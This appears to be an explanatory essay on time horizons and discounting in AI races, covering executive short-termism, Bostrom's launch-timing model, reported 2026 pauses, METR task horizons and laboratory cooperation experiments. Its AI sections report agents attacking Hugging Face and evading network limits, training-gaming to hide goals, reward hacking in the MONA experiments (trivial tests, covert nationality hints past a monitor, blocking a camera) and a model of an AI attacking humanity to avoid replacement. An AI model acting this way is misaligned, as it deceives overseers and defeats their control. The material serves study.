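Managers may be less patient than their companies' hurdle rates suggest. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* discusses a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in which financial executives said they would forgo profitable investments to meet an earnings target. In a survey by Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014), 79% of executives and board members felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years, though 73% thought their companies should plan at least three years ahead.

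Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that companies that just met Wall Street's profit forecasts had slower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards, and that managers who just missed the forecasts were paid less. In his model, the pressure to meet forecasts raises a company's value by about 1%, because it disciplines managers whose interests differ from those of shareholders. It also lowers social welfare by about 1% and slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, because society gains more from research than the company that pays for it does.

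Short-term pressure can slow a race between AI companies if managers cut research to improve this quarter's profit. It favours speed only if managers cut safety work in particular, or if investors reward rapid releases. A developer that is not publicly traded has no quarterly forecast to meet, but it may need to show investors progress before its next funding round.

Companies' beliefs about each other's patience may matter as much as their actual patience. Most chief executives told Poterba and Summers that their company took a longer view than its main domestic competitors, which can't be true of the average company. Developers with the same bias would underestimate their rivals' willingness to keep an agreement, so they would be less willing to start out careful themselves.

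### Leaders and their terms of office

In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein (2017) argues that leaders of established powers who focus on the near term tend to cooperate with a rising power, because the gains are immediate while the threat is distant and uncertain. They start to compete once they worry about the longer term. This fits the earlier example of preventive war, in which only the patient state rejected the deal and fought.

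Krebs and Rapport (2012), in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons*, draw on a theory that people think about distant events abstractly, in terms of goals, and about near events concretely, in terms of practical difficulties. A government might therefore support a pause that is five years away but object when officials have to decide which data centres to switch off, even if its discount rate has not changed.

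Terms of office are easier to model. Suppose a leader cares only about payoffs while in office and weights those years equally. In the payoff table, breaking an agreement gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later year, so the leader keeps it if they expect at least one more year in office. A leader with a 20% chance of losing office each year expects four more. A leader in the last year of a final term expects none and would break the agreement, and a rival that foresees this faces something like a known last round. Legislatures and ministries that outlast the leader can prevent the breach if they have a say in the decision.

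A short term in office can also weaken a leader's temptation to race, because the prize may come only after the leader has left. A modeller should therefore represent tenure by a continuation probability (q) and check which payoffs arrive before the leader leaves. Many leaders care what happens to their country afterwards, but no survey of hurdle rates measures how much.

### Present bias

Most of the models so far assume that a player discounts at a constant rate. People often discount heavily between today and the near future, but much less between two later dates. This is *present bias*. The usual way to model it is to give successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, with β below 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Fudenberg and Koh's profit function.)

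Present bias makes plans inconsistent over time. Suppose a pause would lower a developer's payoff by 4 points in the year it starts and raise it by 6 points a year later, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A year in advance, the developer values the loss at 2 and the gain at 3, so it plans to pause. When the year arrives, the loss is 4 and the gain is still 3, so it puts the pause off until next year, when it will do the same. A developer with a constant discount rate would compare 4 with 6δ both times, so it would keep to its plan.

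Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, apply this kind of discounting to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and find that it makes cooperation harder to sustain. With the numbers in the payoff table, the condition for keeping an agreement under grim trigger becomes

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 without present bias and 0.67 at β = 0.5.

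A company may sincerely plan to spend more on safety next year and then cut the budget when next year comes. Earnings targets and elections can produce this pattern even if nobody involved is present-biased, because the pressure always falls on the current quarter or the next vote.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, raises the opposite possibility, that people might put off launching a superintelligence forever. He compares them to a swimmer who hesitates to enter cold water, which would imply a discount rate of around 50% a minute if the rate were constant. He expects competition to prevent endless delay, but not necessarily if a single developer or an international body controls the decision. Present bias can therefore speed up or slow down development, because it leads people to postpone whatever is unpleasant now, which is likely to be the pause for a company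 and may be the launch for a nervous regulator.

### Whose future counts

The rest of Bostrom's paper shows that even a known discount rate doesn't determine how long to wait. A single decision-maker chooses when to launch superintelligence to maximize the expected remaining life of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would give them 1,400 years by holding their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching is better unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years.

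The decision-maker can also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that this chance falls at a continuous rate s. People die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. With a discount rate r on future years of life, the best time to launch is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r+s)}{m_0-m_1},$$

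or immediately if this is negative. Bostrom derives a similar formula for the case where life after the launch is better as well as longer. The table assumes that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. The third row applies that second formula, and the others come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Life after a successful launch | Discount rate r | Best wait if the initial risk is 20% | Best wait if it is 50% |
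|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 0% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| As good as now | 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 0% | 6 months | 9.2 years |
| Twice as good | 3% | none | 6.7 years |

Impatience delays the launch in the first pair of rows and brings it forward in the second pair. If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of the benefit is centuries away, while the risk of dying in the launch is immediate. If it also makes life better, the improvement starts straight away, so an impatient person wants to launch sooner.

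The best launch date also depends on whose life the decision-maker is considering. With a 50% initial risk and no discounting, the formula gives a wait of 4 months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would make the best date earlier.

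This calculation excludes people who are not yet born. Bostrom leaves their interests for later work, but notes that they can justify very long delays. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the best wait is about 38 years, given the same 50% initial risk and the same safety progress. Equally patient people may therefore disagree over whether to wait 4 months or 38 years because they disagree about whether to count future people.

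Maximizing expected years of life is open to dispute as a goal. Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of people a launch would kill. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96% of the population would then be justified, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Many people who would accept a gamble with their own life would reject such a launch.

The model includes no rival developers, so its waiting times describe what a decision-maker might want, not what competing developers would do. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the date. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months, far shorter than most of the waits in the table.

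### The pauses of 2026

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, asking for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

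Even an impatient AI company could want everyone to slow down, since both developers in the payoff table prefer mutual care to mutual speed at any discount rate. A call for a general slowdown is therefore not evidence that a company takes a long view. A developer shows patience only when it stays careful although going fast would bring a higher payoff today. A leading company might also have less admirable reasons to want a general slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

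OpenAI has twice paused training unilaterally. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, which the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training.

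If a two-week pause delayed a prize by two weeks, even a company that discounted the future at 100% a year would lose less than 3% of the prize's present value. Losing ground to rivals is the greater risk, but at least four motives could lead a company to accept it.

| Reason for the pause | What would end it |
|---|---|
| The company cares a lot about later years | Safety research catches up |
| It has learned that its systems are more dangerous than it thought | It fixes the fault |
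| It fears liability for another incident | The legal risk falls |
| It expects regulation and wants to prepare for it or influence it | The government settles the rules |

OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition fits the second row best, but the safeguards would also reduce OpenAI's legal risk. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Each of the four motives is plausible, and a company could have all of them.

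New information can greatly change how long a decision-maker pauses, even if its patience stays the same. In a version of Bostrom's model with a discount rate of 3%, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the first AGI is and learns from tests that the AGI passes or fails. If AGI is available immediately, the wait under the best policy averages 1.4 years when the true initial risk is 1% and 8.9 years when it is 99%. An observer who didn't know the test results might think the decision-maker who waited longer was far more patient.

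The expected pace of safety research matters too. Bostrom supposes that progress would be fast for the first 1.3 years after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and much slower after that. Without tests, the best pause is then 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and at 50% it stays the same even if people's yearly risk of dying doubles while they wait. A request for "an extra year or two" could reflect this kind of belief about research rather than any particular discount rate.

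If a company chose on its own to pause for a long time, we could at least infer an upper limit on its discount rate. Suppose a developer thinks that launching now has a 70% chance of success and that waiting two years would improve the odds. Ignoring rivals and any profits in the meantime, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of success rises to at least the level in the table.

| Discount rate | Chance of success needed after two years |
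|---|---|
| 3% | 74% |
| 7% | 80% |
| 12.2% | 88% |
| 20% | more than 100% |

If the developer waited, an observer could rule out a discount rate of 20%. To choose among the lower rates, the observer would also need to know how much safer the developer expected its system to become.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker evidence than the pauses. It is voluntary, and because it sets no limit on speed, an impatient company gives up little by signing it. It also can't help a company with a present bias, which would need a commitment that it could not abandon when keeping it required a sacrifice.

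Refusing to slow down is just as ambiguous. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports the US president taking this position on the same day. A government might do so because it cares little about what happens after the next election, because it thinks the danger is small, or because it expects China to press ahead regardless.

A choice between options that differ only in when they produce returns would be better evidence of a developer's patience. For example, a company might choose between two research projects with similar risks and costs, one of which produces returns in two years and the other in eight. A pause that continued after the company had fixed the fault that prompted it and the investigations had closed would also be a sign of patience.

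## The time horizons of AI systems

An AI system could itself become a player in these games. When people say that such a system has a long horizon, they may mean that it can complete long tasks, that its training rewarded results over a long period, or that its aims extend far into the future. Only the last corresponds to a high discount factor δ.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program that invests ten dollars a month until 2070 serves a distant goal but can do almost nothing else. A language model rewarded in training for predicting one word at a time can still write a coherent essay.

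### What METR's time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *task time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

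According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. For an 80% success rate, Naam gives the same model a horizon of only 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

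In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work required judgment. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

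The trend in these horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

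Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly scored by computer. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam estimates that agents can handle research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. His OpenAI estimate includes an adjustment he made for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

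None of these figures measures patience. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, and AI agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. To estimate δ, researchers would have to offer the system a choice between a smaller result now and a larger one later, and METR's tasks contain no such choice. The tasks also come with their goals already set, so success at them doesn't show what a system would pursue without an assigned goal. A longer task horizon still matters because a system with distant aims would be better able to act on them.

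### The argument against long-term planning agents

In 2024 Michael Cohen and four colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in *Science* that sufficiently capable long-term planning agents would be dangerous whatever their task. Such an agent prefers the plan it expects to best serve its goal over a long period. If the goal is to maximize reward, and people might one day withhold the reward, the agent has a reason to take control away from them.

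The length of the period an agent's goal covers matters because taking control lowers its reward at first and raises it later. Suppose an agent loses 10 points of reward by making an attempt and then gains an extra half point at every later step. The attempt is worthwhile only if the goal extends more than 20 steps beyond it.

Cohen and colleagues also argued that tests could not show that such an agent was safe. An agent that recognised a test would do best by behaving well until the test ended, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to take control would itself be dangerous. They therefore proposed that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

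The argument is strongest for an agent that chooses its plans to maximize long-term reward. Training over long periods might instead produce a system with habits that happened to earn reward, and such a system might not pursue reward in new situations. A ban would also be hard to define, because a developer can divide a long project into short tasks and have a person or another program choose each one.

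### Short-horizon systems under human direction

Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that developers may not need long-term planning agents to remain competitive. They imagined a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive. The all-AI firm has a large advantage only if superior intelligence greatly improves long-term strategy, which Barak and Edelman doubt. In weather forecasting, a sophisticated model beats a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the seasonal average. If markets and politics are similarly unpredictable, superior intelligence may barely improve a ten-year plan.

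They also expect the most useful systems to come from training on short tasks, because long ones give the systems little to learn from. Suppose each step of a project has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system gets its reward only if it finishes. It would finish 37% of projects with 100 steps, but fewer than 1% of those with 500.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for people directing AI systems. Teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman acknowledge that the person is now probably superfluous. They reply that chess is far more predictable than running a company. They also cite Swedish army intelligence tests on which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than future members of professions such as medicine. Critics answered that companies and voters also select for charisma and luck, which would lower leaders' average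 score even if intelligence helped at every level.

A more serious objection is that long-term strategy doesn't always require detailed forecasts. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future. A system that was only slightly better at accumulating them could gain a large advantage over several years, even if it predicted elections no better than anyone else.

Critics also doubted that systems trained on short tasks would keep pursuing only short-term goals. One reason is that developers may start rewarding results over longer periods. If a programming system learns to fool the tests its code must pass, the developer might start rewarding it for how the business performs over the next month. If it then learns to manipulate the monthly figures, the developer might switch to yearly ones.

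The other reason applies even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose a system acquires a distant aim by accident during training and understands that poor results would lead its developers to alter it. It then has a reason to do well on every short task to preserve that aim. Its scores would match those of a system that cared only about the tasks, so further training on those tasks would not remove the aim. Barak and Edelman argue that training will reliably produce a distant aim only if the aim is connected with success at short tasks. In the critics' story, that connection exists because almost any distant aim gives the system a reason to succeed. Nobody has established how often training produces such aims.

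### Training one step at a time

Barak and Edelman considered a programming system that writes the tests for its own later code. It could write a faulty test now to earn easy rewards later, but they argued that it would not learn to do so if training rewarded each task separately. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind.

Their method is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase the sum of its present and future rewards, with each later reward weighted by a discount factor γ. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so a reward earned later cannot reinforce an earlier step. To keep the system useful for long projects, an overseer judges in advance how much each step will help and adds that judgment to the reward. In state s, the system therefore learns to choose the action a that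 maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the system has no incentive to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that it had never seen. The myopic version had a lower measured score and wrote better code.
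- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The myopic version did about as well as possible without using nationality.
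- **Boxes and a camera.** A simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. By first blocking the camera with one box, the agent could score with both. Agents became more likely to do this as the number of future steps in their training objective grew. An agent that optimized one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box as intended.

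The third experiment also shows that a horizon can be too short. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to optimize over more steps to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, however, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to block the camera.

The overseer must not base its approval on what happens later. In a variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each decision, and the approval depended on the result. Hidden hints about nationality returned because they now improved the approval score. Myopic training also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. A system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

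The method's main drawback is that a system cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can usually detect and correct cheating in them. In a race, adopting the method would resemble careful development in the payoff table, since a developer that adopted it alone could fall behind.

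These experiments also do not resolve the critics' second objection. Myopic training removes one incentive to learn long-term schemes, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system might still pursue them for other reasons, such as a character it acquired in another part of its training.

### Trade or conflict with an AI system

Suppose an AI system does have long-term goals of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model humanity and such a system as two players that can each attack the other or leave it alone. The players' payoffs are exactly 1,000 times those in the two developers' payoff table, with attacking in place of fast development, so both sides attack. Grim trigger doesn't help, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

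Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Each contract is small enough that either side can survive a breach and respond by ending trade. A long series of contracts gives both sides something to lose from a war.

An extension of their game shows how much trade can achieve. Let the payoffs, divided by 1,000, be yearly ones. In peace each side gets 3 a year, and trade raises this to 4. An attack takes a year, during which neither side gets anything. After that, the winner gets 5 a year forever and the loser gets 0. The system wins with probability p. As long as there is peace, its developers leave it in place each year with probability q, and otherwise replace it with one that has different aims. If peace is worth g a year, the system does better by attacking if

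$$p>\frac{g\,(1-\delta)}{5\,\delta\,(1-\delta q)}.$$

| Yearly chance of replacement | Attacks above this p: no trade, δ = 0.95 | Trade, δ = 0.95 | Trade, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 84% | never |
| 10% | 22% | 29% | 71% |
| 20% | 13% | 18% | 56% |

Trade makes an attack less attractive in every row, but the risk of replacement matters more. A patient system that expects to be replaced soon will attack even at poor odds, because peace offers it only a few more years of payoffs. This changes if its successor will share its aims, because it then loses nothing by being replaced. A less patient system needs much better odds to attack, because it must fight for a year before it gets the prize.

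The odds may also change over time. The next table gives the value of three plans to a system with δ = 0.95 that can trade.

| Chance of winning now, and in five years | Yearly chance of replacement | Attack now | Trade for five years, then attack | Keep trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 0% | 19 | 33 | 80 |
| 20%, 90% | 0% | 19 | 84 | 80 |
| 20%, 90% | 10% | 19 | 54 | 28 |
| 20%, 90% | 50% | 19 | 10 | 8 |

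A patient system keeps trading if its position is secure and its odds will stay poor. If it expects much better odds and a good chance of surviving until then, it waits and attacks later. If it will probably be gone before its odds improve, it attacks now. During the first five years, observers could not distinguish the system that will keep trading from the one that is waiting to attack.

Humanity can foresee this too. In the second row, humanity has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks now, which is worth 76 at the same discount factor. Lasting peace is worth 80, but five years of peace followed by an attack from a stronger system is worth only 25. Humanity therefore does better by attacking first if it thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the system is waiting to attack. The same commitment problem can lead a declining state to fight a rising one.

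Humanity might instead offer the system better terms as it grows stronger. At 90% odds, the system would accept any share of at least 4.3 a year. If trade still produced 8 a year in total, humanity would keep 3.7, and the whole arrangement would be worth about as much to humanity as attacking now. If human work had lost its value by then, so that the two sides together produced no more than the system could alone, humanity would keep only 0.7 a year, and the arrangement would be worth 29, compared with 76 for attacking now. Peace through trade therefore depends heavily on whether human work is still valuable to a much more capable system.

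A system that expects to become weaker faces the opposite problem. Suppose its chance of winning a fight is 50% now but will fall to 5% next year as human defences improve, and that its developers won't replace it. Attacking now is worth 47.5. Trading would be worth 80 if humanity kept to equal terms, but only 8.5 if humanity cut the system's share next year to what it could then gain by fighting. Property rights would prevent the attack only if the system believed that courts would still enforce them once it was no longer dangerous.

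An AI system's dependence on people can also prevent conflict. Suppose a victorious system could produce only 4 a year because it needed people to run power stations and build chips. If trade also brought it 4 a year and it faced no risk of replacement, it would gain nothing by attacking, whatever its odds of winning.

In all these results, humanity is a single player. In a race, one company may decide whether to shut a system down, and that company would lose the system's work and might expect its rivals to keep their own systems running. A patient system waiting for better odds would benefit from that rivalry.

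## Experiments with people

Economists can control how long players expect a laboratory game to last, whereas they can't make a real company more patient to see what happens. To make a game open-ended, they let chance decide after each round whether there will be another. For a fully patient player, a continuation probability (q) of 0.75 is equivalent to a discount factor (δ) of 0.75 in an endless game. To give a game a known end, they announce the number of rounds.

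The stopping rule replaces discounting in the algebra, but subjects in the laboratory don't have to wait for their payoffs. Dal Bó (2005) ignores time preference in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* because subjects received all their money at the end of the session. Time preference would hardly matter even if they were paid after every round, since a person who discounted the future at 100% a year would value a payment one minute away only about two parts in a million less than an immediate one. These experiments therefore test how people respond to q and to N, the distance to a known end, and provide almost no evidence about δ.

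In 1993, Feinberg and Husted simulated discounting by shrinking the payoffs after every round. Subjects cooperated more when the payoffs shrank more slowly, but the effect was small.

### Dice against a fixed number of rounds

Dal Bó had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas against strangers over computers. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the game continued with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths under those probabilities. No two students played each other in more than one game. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games under each rule.

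| Round | q = 0.5 | Exactly two rounds | q = 0.75 | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 13 | 46 | 35 |
| 2 | 26 | 7 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 20 | | 39 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 | | 35 | 11 |

Players in the third and fourth columns expected the same number of rounds, but more of them cooperated in round one when the end was uncertain. In the last round of four-round games, cooperation was about as rare as in single-round games, where it was 9% to 10%. Backward induction implies no cooperation in any round of a four-round game, but 35% of players cooperated in the first round.

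Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. The ordinary threshold for cooperation under grim trigger is 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second, so at q = 0.5 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. The stricter, even-odds threshold applies to a player who gives its rival a 50% chance of reciprocating. It is 0.67 with both sets, so it would not have predicted this difference.

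In other experiments, the even-odds threshold predicted behavior better. Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects write down complete strategies for a game with an ordinary threshold of 0.72 and an even-odds threshold of 0.82. At q = 0.5, 53% chose to always defect. At q = 0.75, above only the ordinary threshold, 47% still did. At q = 0.9, above both thresholds, 14% did.

### How well the thresholds predict

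In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette combined the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a game, by the number of games they had played.

| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the ordinary threshold | 34 | 14 | 17 |
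| At or above the ordinary threshold | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Below the even-odds threshold | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| At or above the even-odds threshold | 54 | 56 | 63 |

As subjects gain experience, cooperation becomes rare in games where it cannot be an equilibrium. Only about half of subjects cooperate in games where it can be, so the equilibrium thresholds are more reliable for predicting when cooperation will be rare than when it will occur.

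Cooperation rates also differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. One game has payoffs equivalent to those in the payoff table for developers A and B, except that a player who cooperates alone gets −15 instead of 0. The ordinary threshold is still 0.5, but the even-odds threshold is 0.9. Hardly anyone cooperated at q = 0.75, which is between the two thresholds.

Dal Bó and Fréchette predict cooperation more accurately from the minimum confidence in the other player that makes it worthwhile to start by cooperating. For the payoff table at q = 0.8, this minimum is 14%. Among experienced subjects in games that pass the even-odds test, cooperation is about 11 percentage points higher for each 10-point drop in the minimum.

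The subjects' strategies resemble the threats in the theory. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together account for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers elicited or estimated strategies. Many subjects use tit for tat even though it is not subgame perfect, which means its threat to punish is not always credible.

Luck also affects whether people cooperate. Subjects whose last game happened to run for 15 rounds were 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next stranger than those whose last game ran for 5. Having had a previous partner who started out cooperating raised the likelihood by 12 points. One broken agreement might likewise affect how an AI company negotiates with someone else.

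### Learning to defect before the end

People cooperate more in longer games with a known end, as we would expect if Nash was right that they cannot reason backwards through many moves. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, because there are more rounds to benefit from it, while the loss from trusting the wrong person stays the same.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) compared games of different lengths whose payoffs made a cooperative start equally attractive, as measured by how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. Similar shares of subjects cooperated in the first round, so the extra rounds alone made little difference. This counts against the idea that people cooperate in long games because the backward reasoning is too hard.

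Embrey and colleagues also re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, which seemed to contradict one another because people defected earlier with experience in some and later in others. They found two processes. Beginners often alternate between cooperating and defecting, but gradually learn to cooperate up to some round, provided the other player does, and then defect until the end. At first, this reduces early defections. Once people play this way, the round in which they first defect gets steadily earlier, as backward induction implies. This can be very slow. In simulations based on the subjects' own learning, some cooperation survived even after a great many games.

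People seem to anticipate how a known end affects play in a repeated game. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects to predict the other player's moves. The predictions were mostly accurate, and subjects expected play to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

A random end does not always increase cooperation, however. In a public-goods experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, people contributed no more on average when the end was uncertain than when they knew it, although contributions fell more sharply as a known end approached.

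### When a longer future brings conflict

In these experiments, both players can still respond after a breach. Other researchers have tested games in which fighting or a shift in power has lasting effects, and in those games a longer future leads to worse outcomes.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the prediction that states fight because the winner gains a lasting advantage. Their subjects could settle or fight, and they fought more often when the contest was more likely to continue.

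Tingley (2011) studied the commitment problem. His subjects repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, which gave one side reason to fear worse terms later. A higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes that both sides could have avoided by agreement.

The rules of these two experiments rewarded different behavior than Dal Bó's did, so the participants need not have been more aggressive than his students. To show whether a longer future helps, an experiment on AI agreements would therefore have to specify whether a cheated rival can catch up.

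### A reward that arrives later

Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) varied the delay before the reward in a collective-risk game, in which members of a group contribute money towards a shared target and will probably lose the reward if they miss it. Players immediately received any money they kept back. The reward for reaching the target came the next day in one treatment and several weeks later in another. In the third, the experimenters spent it on planting trees, whose benefits would come over decades and go mostly to other people.

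No group in the third treatment reached the target, while a delay of several weeks reduced success much less. The third treatment changed who benefited as well as when, so impatience alone cannot explain the failure. Someone who cared about their own distant future but not about strangers would have acted the same way.

### How many reactions people foresee

Kirchsteiger and colleagues (2016) and Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2020) studied whether people foresee the reactions to a broken agreement, using games in which players form and cut links with one another.

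Kirchsteiger and colleagues found evidence against both complete myopia and full farsightedness. Their subjects typically looked about two steps ahead. Among the networks that were stable for myopic players, groups tended to settle on those that players could sustain with little foresight.

Foreseeing two steps would not be enough to hold together the full pact among six developers, because its members need to foresee three. The developers could make up for this by stating in the agreement what would happen after each departure, so that a member could read the third step instead of working it out.

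### An AI race in the laboratory

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported an experiment framed as a technology race. Two people, each playing a company, chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

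Each round also paid a small amount:

| Player's choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

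The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people and their choices from round two onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The experimenters compared the 60% and 90% treatments, as planned in advance, and found no difference. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. The experimenters added the 10% treatment later. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not once the analysis accounts for other factors. Its mix of participants also differed, with 69% from South Africa compared with 23% and 43% in the other two treatments.

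The payoffs help explain why a higher maximum risk deterred so few people. The next table shows one player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| What the players do | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

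A player can beat a rival that always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, which carries only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. A real developer may not be able to take a small risk once and then stop.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

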